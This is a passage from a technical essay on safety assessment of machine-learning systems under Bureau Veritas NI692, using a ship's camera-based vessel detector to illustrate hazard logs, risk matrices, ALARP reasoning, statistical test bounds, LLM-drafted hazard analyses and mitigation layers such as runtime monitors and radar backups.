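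The appendix is, however, a poor model for a risk assessment. It lists overfitting as a hazard, meaning that the model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Overfitting belongs in the causes column, because it endangers nobody until the model is in use, when it can cause harm by failing to detect a boat. The same is true of underfitting, wrong labels and inconsistent preprocessing. No entry mentions a collision or an injury, and the nearest are "Dangerous actions" and "Unsafe or inefficient navigation". One entry, on version control, gives "Lack of dataset version control" as both the cause and the consequence.

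If every cause has its own row, nobody adds up how often the detector misses a boat for any reason. The mitigation column is also risky to copy, because most of its entries describe work as already done, such as "Proper partitioning has been performed". A company could paste in that claim without doing the work. The note's list of foreseeable malfunctions, which includes delayed object detection and loss of input data, is a better starting point.

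The tables leave out likelihood, which is also missing from the note's required fields, and severity, which the note makes optional. Yet Bureau Veritas says the risk assessment should determine whether the safeguards keep operation "within acceptable risk levels", which requires some idea of how often harm will occur.

The omission is defensible. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. If the field were compulsory, assessors might invent numbers to fill it.

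The car industry has a partial solution. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, analysts start by rating the severity of the harm, the *exposure* (how often the dangerous situation arises) and the *controllability* (how easily the people involved can avoid the harm), rather than the probability that a component fails. These ratings determine a safety level, which sets how strict the later requirements are. The depot analysis uses this scheme and distinguishes speeds below and above 10 mph, and areas with and without restrictions on pedestrians. A shipping company can similarly estimate exposure by counting encounters with small boats at night, long before it knows how often the detector will miss one.

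NI692 also does not require companies to say how they found the hazards in the risk assessment, though they must describe and justify their methods in the bias assessment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI developers publish their hazard analysis method so that outsiders can judge their claims about risk. Reviewers of ship systems could easily close this gap by asking for the same.

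### How good are the methods?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, analysed the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They found the three techniques about equally easy to use and understand. They identified a larger number of distinct safety requirements with STPA, but it took more time.

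The experiment only weakly supports using STPA when there is time for it. The students had little or no experience with the techniques, and none of the systems used machine learning. The researchers measured effectiveness by the number of different requirements, but a longer list may contain more that are trivial.

Measuring what analysts miss is harder because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare with. One indirect approach is to apply two methods to the same system. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a case study of an aircraft wheel brake in which STPA found hazards that the aviation industry's usual process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study.

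Another approach is to measure how often experts agree. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, had two safety engineers independently review each of 3,000 hazard assessments from car projects. The engineers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, but they had trained on the same definitions and were reviewing existing assessments. Two engineers writing assessments from scratch would probably agree less often.

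Combining the methods therefore makes sense. STPA suits the ship, the officer and the screen, and the ML FMEA suits the provider's development process. A checklist at the end can help find forgotten causes.

### One row of a hazard log

Engineers collect the results in a hazard log, a register they update throughout the system's life. Interviewees in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) kept theirs in spreadsheets, and one said this made it hard to trace hazards accurately as the system developed. The table lists the fields of one complete entry for the vessel detector, using invented numbers.

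| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07: at night, a small vessel is on a collision course and the software gives no warning before it comes within 1.7 nautical miles |
| Harm | Collision; two deaths on a fishing boat |
| Causes in the data | Few night images; few small vessels |
| Causes in development | Preprocessing shrinks images until small boats vanish; confidence threshold too high |
| Causes in use | Salt on the lens; route through fishing grounds that the data do not cover |
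| Severity | Deaths |
| Likelihood and its basis | 50 such encounters a year (voyage records); the detector misses 10% (early test), which makes 5 a year; radar and officer together miss 1 in 500 of those (assumption); one collision in 100 years |
| Safety requirement | Warn of at least 98% of these vessels in time |
| Mitigation layers | Radar; officer's lookout; lens cleaning; more night images for training |
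| Evidence needed | Test on night images of small vessels; sea trial |
| Residual risk | One collision in 500 years, if the detector meets the requirement |
| Owner and status | Provider's safety engineer; open |
| Review triggers | New camera, new route, retraining, any missed vessel |

The likelihood entry is more useful than a label such as "low" because a reviewer can question each of its parts. The weakest part is the assumption that the radar and the officer miss only one vessel in 500. Small wooden or plastic boats can be hard to see on radar too, and the officer may have come to rely on the screen.

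### Risk matrices

Many companies convert severity and likelihood into a rating with a risk matrix. Here is a simple one, with likelihoods for a single ship:

| Likelihood | Minor damage | Serious injury | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years or more often | Medium | High | High |
| Once in 10 to 1,000 years | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Low | Low | Medium |

The risk from a missed fishing boat starts at one collision in 100 years, which is rated "high". If the provider meets the 98% requirement, the risk falls to one collision in 500 years, but the rating is still "high".

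Suppose the company splits the remaining hazard into four equally likely rows for darkness, rain, glare and swell. Each row then stands for one collision in 2,000 years and is rated "medium", although the total risk is unchanged. NI692's practice of listing causes as hazards could therefore hide an unacceptable risk by spreading it over many rows that each look tolerable. The choice of unit can also change the rating without changing the risk. One collision in 100 years per ship is one in five years for a fleet of 20, which moves the hazard up a row.

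A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. The fishing boat, with two deaths once in 500 years, gets a "high" rating, while a ferry collision that kills 20 people once in 1,200 years gets a "medium". Yet the ferry collision causes about four times as many deaths per year on average. Louis Anthony Cox described this kind of reversal in his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*.

Risk matrices remain popular because they are quick, and they separate trivial problems from serious ones. They are also hard to avoid when the likelihood is little more than a guess. But a company that has numerical estimates should show them beside the rating, and a reviewer should check how the company divided the hazards.

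### As low as reasonably practicable

A rating does not settle whether a company has done enough. British safety regulation uses the test that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define it as reducing risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefits. They apply it to ML models by calculating a model's risk as its expected cost:

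$$R_m = \sum_{s}\sum_{o} P(s)\,P(o \mid s)\,I(s,o)$$

Here *P(s)* is the probability of a situation, *P(o | s)* is the probability that the model produces output *o* in that situation, and *I(s, o)* is the resulting loss. A model therefore has no risk apart from its development cost until someone acts on its output.

The paper's example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The network was tested on 246 images, and the paper compares three strategies: an inspector checks every weld, the model decides alone, or a mixed strategy in which an inspector checks only the welds the model flags as cracked or incompletely penetrated. For a sound weld, the inspector costs £350 and the mixed strategy about £44. For a cracked weld, inspection and repair cost £1,350, while the mixed strategy costs about £3,441 because the model sometimes overlooks a crack that later causes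 an expensive failure. If the three types of defect are equally common, the mixed strategy is cheaper than inspecting every weld only when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

The best choice therefore depends on how common defects are as well as how good the model is. The calculation also allows for limited testing. Although the model correctly classified all 60 test images of welds with incomplete penetration, the researchers still assume that it would classify about 1 in 64 such welds as sound. They then calculate how much it is worth paying for more testing, which is at most £5,107 for another 100 images of such welds.

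They consider the risk ALARP once further verification costs more than it gains. That is more lenient than English law. Since a coal-mining case in 1949, courts have allowed a safety measure to be left out only if its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk. The example also assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which makes the model look worse by comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic.

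The same reasoning works for the vessel detector. Meeting the 98% requirement would reduce the expected number of collisions over ten years from 0.1 to 0.02 per ship. If the company puts the cost of a collision with two deaths at £4 million, the reduction is worth £320,000 per ship. If enough night images to meet the requirement cost £60,000, the company would have no good reason not to buy them, even for a single ship.

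But the decision depends on how often radar and officer miss a vessel, which the company assumed to be one in 500 and has not measured. If they miss only one in 50,000, the benefit shrinks to £3,200 and the images cost almost 19 times as much as they save.

### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so engineers have begun using large language models to draft it. Early results looked encouraging. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a model drafted 50 unsafe control actions for an aircraft's automatic brake. Human reviewers judged 39 of them correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. The model also drafted 50 loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe action could occur, and the reviewers judged 49 of them correct and useful.

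These figures probably overstate the model's performance. The brake is an example from the public STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training. An engineer also reviews and extends the list of unsafe actions before the model writes the scenarios. The percentages reflect only wrong entries in the draft, not hazards missing from it.

Wu and colleagues set a harder test with their 3,000 industrial cases of a car that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. Nine language models had to describe the hazard and then rate exposure, severity and controllability, and a fixed table converted these ratings into a safety level. The researchers scored the levels by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The best model reached 0.261. A few simple rules based on speed, distance and the type of road user reached 0.171 and beat 5 of the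 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Many of the errors were dangerous because they underestimated the risk. The models put 14.9% of the cases that needed a safety level into the class that needs no special safety measures. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning first, which may reassure a reviewer, the figure rose to 41.0%. The models had particular trouble rating controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing down 33 metres from a pedestrian. The engineers thought that most drivers could avoid an accident, but the model rated the situation as hard to control and raised the safety level by two steps.

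Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions but rate risks badly. In those descriptions, the models were almost perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of cause and effect was only 0.200 out of 1. Flaws in the test may explain part of that low score. In one published example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road that is missing from the printed scenario. The study also covers only one type of malfunction, and newer models may do better than the ones it tested.

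The choice of model also affects how many unsafe control actions an analysis finds. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The number found ranged from 45 per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. These counts measure thoroughness, not correctness, but a company that used only GPT-4o would not have known that its list was comparatively short.

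Tetteh and colleagues also describe typical faults of such tools, including invented safety standards, constraints too vague to test, and missing records of which prompt produced which result. Their tool reduces these risks with ordinary software. For every controller, control action and type of unsafe action, it creates an empty field, which the model must fill in or mark as not applicable with a reason. Other checks flag words such as "adequate" and "timely" and compare the standards the model cites with a reference list. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, adding 21 specific rules to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

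For the vessel detector, a language model could usefully propose missed warnings, false alarms and ways in which the officer might misread the screen. An engineer who knows the ship should still set the severity and likelihood. The engineer should also list the hazards before reading the model's draft, because a fluent list of 183 entries makes it easy to overlook a missing hazard.

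## What can test results prove about the risk?

A test can show that a system's error rate is probably below a certain limit in conditions like those of the test. The limit depends on the number of independent trials, and a few thousand images support only modest claims. In an early test, the vessel detector missed 10% of small vessels at night, while its safety requirement allows 2%. The provider has to decide what score will count as a pass before it tests an improved version.

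### Setting an acceptance criterion

Bureau Veritas expects the provider to justify both the metric and the acceptable score for each test. The sample evaluation report in NI692 includes a reason for measuring accuracy (it shows how well the model handles new data) but no reason why a score of 0.90 is high enough.

Accuracy is also the wrong metric for the detector. If 92% of the test images show empty water, a model that never draws a box is right on 92% of them and passes. The provider should instead measure *recall*, the share of real vessels that the model finds, and apply the limit on false alarms.

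A defensible criterion starts from the harm, as the detector's 98% requirement does. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows the system to overlook a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images on the approach and confirms a sign if the neural network detects it in at least six, so it takes seven misses to overlook one. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *q*, independently of the other images, the probability of overlooking the sign is

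$$P = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} q^i (1-q)^{12-i}$$

*P* equals the permitted 2 in 10,000 when *q* is about 0.124. Pai sets the criterion at 0.1 to leave a margin, so on these assumptions a network that fails on one image in ten is acceptable, with *P* at about 1 in 20,000.

Criteria can also come from a comparison with people. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that sorts patients with retinal disease by urgency. Researchers tested it against eight specialists. The model classified 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist did so 20 times. This suggests the model is at least as good as that specialist at avoiding a dangerous mistake, though the counts are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

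Reviewers should look closely at exceptions to the criteria. Bureau Veritas lets the deployer specify factors, such as heavily blurred images, that justify missing a criterion while the system is running. Salt spray also blurs images, so such an exception could excuse a missed criterion in the weather when the officer most needs the detector.

### The margin of error around a score

The model in the sample report scores 0.905 on its test data, just above the criterion of 0.90. Whether its true accuracy also exceeds 0.90 depends on the number of test images, which is missing from the sample. For a measured accuracy *p̂* on *n* independent images, an approximate lower bound is

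$$L = \hat{p} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% bound. If the provider repeated the test many times with fresh images, the bound would lie below the true accuracy about 95% of the time. With the vessel detector's 5,000 test images, *L* is about 0.898, so the test has not shown that the model meets the criterion. The provider would need about 9,300 images to raise the bound to 0.90.

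Some certification methods are more cautious. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. It needs about 60,000 images for the same margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence. The paper acknowledges that, because of this caution, developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough. Pai uses the same inequality with a wider margin, 0.012, but accepts only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. This requires 26,393 independent samples, compared with about 6,800 under the usual approximation.

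Three other scores in the sample report pass on average but have minimums below the criterion:

| Test | Criterion | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the model's box and the correct box | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on deliberately altered images | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The overlap criterion explicitly applies to the mean, so the low minimum does not violate it. For the other two criteria, it is unclear whether the mean or the minimum has to pass, and what the minimum refers to. If 0.76 is the score in the worst of several weather conditions, it matters more than the mean for a ship in that weather. A provider should say what it averaged over and which figure has to pass.

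### The rule of three

The formula for *L* fails when the model makes no errors, because the margin then shrinks to zero however small the test was. If the detector misses a proportion *p* of vessels, the probability of *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this probability is at least 5% is about 3/*n*. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure, a result known as the *rule of three*.

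The weld classifier that Di Francesco and colleagues studied recognised all 60 test images of one type of defect. By the rule of three, its true error rate for that defect could still be as high as 5%. The researchers' figure of 1 in 64 is lower for two reasons. It covers only one of the three possible wrong answers, that the weld is sound, and it is an average over the plausible rates, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound.

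The next table applies the rule to the vessel detector, assuming 50 night encounters with small vessels per ship each year.

| Claimed miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss | Time for one ship | Time for 20 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 50 | 149 | 3 years | 2 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 60 years | 3 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 600 years | 30 years |

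The company can therefore test the 98% requirement, but a detector that meets it can easily fail the test. A detector that misses only 1% of vessels has just a 22% chance of completing 149 encounters without a miss. If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs 236 encounters. It must fix the number of encounters and the number of allowed misses in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until the result happened to look good.

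### Why video frames are not independent trials

The trials counted in both formulas must be independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Consecutive video frames are usually not independent. A boat that approaches for five minutes appears in 3,000 frames at ten frames per second, and if the model fails to detect its dark hull in one frame, it will probably fail in the next one too.

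Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If the data consist of groups of *m* frames, and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 5,000 test images come from 100 encounters with 50 frames each, and *ρ* is 0.5. They then give only as much information as about 196 independent images, and the lower bound on an accuracy of 0.905 drops from 0.898 to 0.871.

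For the same reason, the miss rate per image does not determine the miss rate per encounter. Pai's network may miss the sign in 10% of images. If these misses are spread evenly, the system overlooks one sign in 20,000, but if they all fall on the same signs, it overlooks one in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Misses can cluster in this way. In Yang and Wang's simulator test, the detector lost one pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, as many as Pai's system examines in total.

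Pai accepts that the images are not independent but argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them. Using it this way is reasonable only if developers also test the miss rate per sign, because a network can meet the per-image criterion and still miss one sign in ten. By the rule of three, the per-sign test needs about 15,000 signs without a miss.

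For the vessel detector, one trial should be one encounter, which succeeds if the warning appears before the boat comes within 1.7 nautical miles. Encounters can still be related, for instance when a ship passes ten similar boats in the same fog. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by letting the probability of a failure depend on whether the previous trial failed.

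### What the formulas assume about the data

The bounds hold only if the test data come from the conditions of use. Suppose the detector is right on 92% of daylight images and 62% of night images. If 5% of the test images are night images, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. On a ship that sails half its hours in darkness, its accuracy is 77%. Testing more images with the same mix would narrow the margin of error around 90.5%, but that figure would still be wrong for this ship. This is one reason assessors also examine scores separately for subsets such as night images.

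The labels must be correct as well. If the people labelling night images overlook 30 of 1,000 small boats, and the model misses the same 30 and ten others, its measured miss rate is about 1%, but the true rate is 4%. Bureau Veritas recommends labelling by people who know the field, with cross-checks where practicable. However, two people may overlook the same boat in the same dark image, so radar records from the same moment would be a better check.

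Some labels depend on what would have happened without an intervention. When an officer turns a ship after a warning, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have collided with the other vessel. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. Engineers can use data recorded before the intervention to simulate what would have happened, but the result depends on their simulation model.

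Finally, developers must not use the test set to tune or choose the model. Suppose a provider trains 20 models, each with a true accuracy of exactly 0.90, and picks the one that scores best on the 5,000 test images. If the models' errors are unrelated, the chosen model will typically score about 0.908. Its lower bound is then just above 0.90, so the provider appears to have shown that its true accuracy exceeds 0.90, which is false. In practice the effect is smaller, because similar models tend to fail on the same images.

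Bureau Veritas says that the training set should not share instances with other datasets. This is too weak for video, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are different instances but almost the same picture, so the provider should assign whole voyages to either training or testing. Hawkins and colleagues go further and require that developers have no access to the final verification data. For more critical systems, they suggest that a separate team or organisation do the verification.

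### Simulation, robustness tests and formal verification

A simulator can quickly produce 30,000 night encounters, including near-collisions too dangerous to stage at sea. If the detector misses none of them, the rule of three gives a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for simulated boats. How well this result applies to real boats depends on how closely the simulator reproduces wet lenses, weak lights and camera noise in the dark. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that the test platform represents the operational one, but do not explain how to produce it. Developers could recreate a few hundred real encounters in the simulator and check whether the detector fails on the same ones.

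Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. If a system misses a boat in a realistic simulated scene, that is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how common such scenes are.

Robustness tests measure how performance changes when the input gets worse. Hawkins and colleagues suggest blurring regions of an image, as dirt on the lens would, to find how much blur a network can tolerate. That limit can be turned directly into a rule for the ship, such as when to clean the lens or stop relying on the detector.

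The robustness test in the NI692 sample is harder to interpret. It uses the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. The sample gives an accuracy of 0.88 on the altered images but not the size of the shift, and almost any model would pass if the shift were small enough. The method also takes only one step, and attacks that take many small steps usually find more errors.

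*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a model has a certain property for every input in a defined set. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than testing a sample of those inputs. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers proved that the regions in which the network issues an alert contain no inconsistent alerts. Such proofs are feasible for this network partly because it takes only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed.

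Proofs are much harder for camera images, because nobody can mathematically define all pictures that contain a fishing boat. Researchers often prove instead that the network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof for changes below 0.06 is little evidence of how well the network works in rain.

Recent research therefore combines statistics for the camera with proofs for the rest of the system. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) sorts a system's possible situations into bins, estimates a range for the detection probability in each, and feeds these ranges into a model of the whole system. For the vessel detector, the bins could be distances, and the model could include how quickly the ship turns.

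All the ranges must be correct at once, so each needs a higher level of confidence. With ten distance bins and 95% confidence overall, each bin needs 99.5%. To show a detection rate of 98% in every bin, the company would need 263 encounters per bin without a miss, instead of 149.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also lets the error bound vary with the system's state, then calculates every position the system could reach. *CUBICS* (2026) replaces a single global failure rate with guarantees for specific situations. These methods make better use of test data, but if the data contain few night images, the bounds for night will be loose or wrong.

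### Can testing demonstrate very low failure rates?

The EU's illustrative criterion for fully automated cars is one death in ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its cars meet this criterion, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving by one car. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

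The problem is worse for software that changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, so testing may have to start again after a model is retrained.

One reply is that engineers know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to include this knowledge. The assessor states a prior confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target *ε*. The method then takes the most pessimistic view that fits this statement. To claim a rate below *p* after *n* trials without a failure, the resulting confidence is

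$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

By RAND's method, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million miles, and one who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

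If engineers were already 90% confident that the true miss rate was a hundred times lower than one vessel in 10,000, they would need about 7,500 encounters instead of 30,000 to support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000. But it is hard to see what could justify such confidence in a neural network. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

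These calculations also assume independent trials. Salako and Muhammad found that when the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, but later falls and eventually approaches zero. It falls because long calm periods can produce long runs of successes even from an unreliable system.

After a single failure, a classifier may need many more successes to restore confidence in it. In one worst-case calculation, a classifier fails after about 900 billion successes. An assessor who ignores whether the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm needs roughly 10 billion more successes to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of further successes is enough. The figures are illustrative, but they are a good reason to record the type of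 every failure.

Another reply is that no single component has to achieve the very low rate. The vessel detector needs to find only 98% of boats, because the radar and the officer should notice most of the others. The detector's requirement can be tested, but the backup from the radar and officer is harder to test. The hazard log includes the assumption that they together miss one in 500 of the boats that the detector misses. To confirm this, the company would need about 1,500 such boats without a failure, and a ship whose detector meets its requirement encounters only about one a year.

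Operating data can eventually provide the numbers that tests before release cannot. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered about 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

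This is strong evidence that the taxis crash less often where they operate. It is weaker evidence for other places, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving earlier experience reduced weight when a system moves to new surroundings, instead of counting it fully or not at all. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, so the result still depends on prior knowledge. Waymo's mileage is also only now approaching the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation for deaths, which applies only if there are no deaths and the software stays the same.

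A shipping company can collect operating data at little risk, because its detector only gives warnings. It can run the detector on 20 ships with the screen switched off and compare the output with the vessels that the crew and radar picked up. This would yield about 1,000 night encounters a year, enough to test the 98% requirement within two months. The comparison would still somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because a boat that the crew, radar and detector all missed would not be recorded.

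## How much do mitigation layers reduce the risk?

Mitigation layers reduce the risk a great deal if they fail for different reasons, but much less if the same conditions weaken all of them. If a monitor overlooks one in ten of the boats that the detector misses, and the officer overlooks one in ten of those in all conditions, one in a hundred gets past both. But fog hides boats from the officer, the camera and any software that checks the camera image. The shipping company relies on two layers, radar and the officer, and assumes in its hazard log that together they miss only one in 500 of the boats that the detector misses.

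### The layers in NI692

Bureau Veritas lists twelve kinds of mitigation layer that companies should implement and document. Two of them apply only to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The table sorts the twelve by their main effect.

| Effect | Layers in NI692 |
|---|---|
| Prevent a failure or misuse | Access restrictions; training of operators and supervisors; safeguards on the reward function (RL) |
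| Detect a failure | Alerts for critical events; human-machine interface; feedback from operators; measures against overconfidence, such as cross-checks by a person |
| Limit the harm | Fall-back plans and fail-safes; redundancies; means to halt or override the system; safety protocols of the sector; circuit breakers (RL) |

Six of the ten general layers work only through the people who operate or supervise the system: training, alerts, the interface, feedback, overrides and the measures against overconfidence. A tired officer weakens all six, so a company should not count them as six independent chances to notice a boat. Two strong preventive measures, better training data and a narrower operational design domain, are missing from the list because they appear elsewhere in the note.

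The company should record five things about each layer. Here is a possible entry for one that compares the detector's output with the radar:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Warn the officer when the radar tracks a vessel that the detector has not marked |
| Justification | Darkness and fog weaken the camera but hardly affect the radar |
| Implementation steps | Match radar tracks to boxes by bearing; set the delay before the alarm; test on recorded voyages |
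| Responsible roles | Provider's developer; shipping company's safety manager |
| Resources | Radar data feed; 20 days of engineering; one sea trial |

None of the five items shows how often the layer fails or which conditions weaken it. A company can therefore document every layer completely and still leave a reviewer unable to work out the residual risk.

The company should also record its reasons for leaving a layer out. "Too expensive" is a poor reason for omitting a thermal camera because a reviewer cannot check it. The company would do better to give the price, explain that thermal cameras also lose range in thick fog, and argue that the radar comparison already covers darkness. The reviewer could then object that small wooden boats reflect radar weakly, and that a thermal camera might be worth its price to detect them.

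### One failure in four operating states

Salt on the camera lens can take the vessel detector through all four of the note's operating states. At the start of the watch, the lens is clean and the detector is in the *normal* state. Spray then dries on the lens and reduces the image's contrast. When the contrast drops below a set limit, the software switches to the *degraded* state, notifies the officer and starts a lens washer. The officer slows the ship, one of the note's sample instructions for this state. At 10 knots instead of 15, the ship and an approaching fishing boat close at 20 knots instead of 25, so a warning at 1.7 nautical miles leaves five minutes instead of four.

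Next, the washer breaks and the salt thickens until the detector can no longer meet its safety requirement, which puts the system in the *fall-back* state. Bureau Veritas distinguishes fail-safes, which act automatically, from fall-back plans, which people carry out. Here, the fail-safe replaces the camera picture with a message that the camera lookout is off, because the officer could mistake an empty picture for clear water. Under the fall-back plan, the officer calls a second person to keep a lookout.

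If no second person is available and the radar fails too, the ship is in the *contingency* state. The note's sample plan for this state is to sound alarms, shut down the ML system and alert the shore centre. This would achieve little here because shutting down the detector does not stop the ship. The company needs an emergency procedure for the ship itself, such as calling the captain and reducing speed further.

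All these steps depend on the software recognising the salt. If the contrast check fails, the detector misses boats while everyone on board believes it is in its normal state. The note's sample validation report includes a simulated test of the four states that requires recovery within two seconds. This test measures how well the system changes state, but may not show whether it would recognise real salt on a lens.

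The limits between the states must also be consistent, but those in the note's examples are hard to reconcile. The sample operational envelope allows operation in fog, while the sample ODD requires visibility above two nautical miles. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, about half a nautical mile. For this detector, fog should trigger the fall-back state. A company could reconcile the examples by treating fog as a degraded state, outside the ODD but inside the envelope, but that state is supposed to involve no immediate risk, and with half a mile of visibility the camera cannot warn of a boat at 1.7 miles.

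### Monitors, redundancy and simple controllers

A *runtime monitor* checks a model while it is working, and can reject its output or raise an alarm. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types by what they examine:

- An *ODD monitor* checks the operating conditions, for instance with a visibility sensor.
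- An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether the input resembles the training data, for instance in brightness.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs of an error in the model's internal values or its output, such as a box that disappears from one frame to the next.

The runtime checks in NI692's sample operation log would not reveal a missed boat. One check requires a confidence of at least 80% for each output, but a missed boat has no bounding box and therefore no confidence score. Another limits the error rate to 0.08. Missed boats count as errors, but the software can calculate this rate only with a record of which boats were really there. At sea, that record has to come from a second source, such as the radar.

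*Redundancy* means having a backup. Bureau Veritas mentions backups of the ML system, the input data and the model. An identical copy of the detector helps if a computer fails, but it will miss the same boats. A different network trained on the same images will probably miss many of them too. The right backup therefore depends on the failure it is meant to cover. A second camera helps when there is salt on one lens, and radar helps in the dark.

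For systems that steer or brake, engineers can add a simple controller that takes over from the ML component. In the *Simplex* architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller, here the neural network, runs the machine as long as the simple one could still bring it to safety. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves that safe range. Engineers verify the simple controller and the switch, and don't need to prove anything about the neural network. However, the guarantee fails if the switch relies on the same network to detect obstacles, because it may not hand over control in time when the network misses one.

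*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version built for a small autonomous vessel. The draft IMO code it cites requires a ship that leaves its operational envelope to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to override the system at any time. When a fast monitor on the vessel raises an alarm, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses one short manoeuvre or holds position until the operator takes over with a joystick. Other software has already limited the choice to manoeuvres in open water.

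The researchers tested the choice of manoeuvre on 40 harbour scenes and ran the whole sequence on the water. Limiting the model's choice makes a disastrous manoeuvre less likely, but nobody has verified that the model chooses well. The system relies on the camera both to find open water and to choose the manoeuvre, so a dirty lens could disrupt both steps. The researchers present the system as a proof of concept and recommend adding other sensors.

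The vessel detector does not control anything, so a simple alarm takes the place of a simple controller. The alarm uses a vessel's successive radar positions to calculate how close the vessel will pass and when. The calculation is short enough for a reviewer to check by hand.

### Why multiplying failure rates can mislead

Suppose the company gives the detector a monitor that checks the camera image, and relies on the officer as a third layer. The next table uses invented failure rates for vessels of all sizes, by day and night.

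| | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 95% | 5% | |
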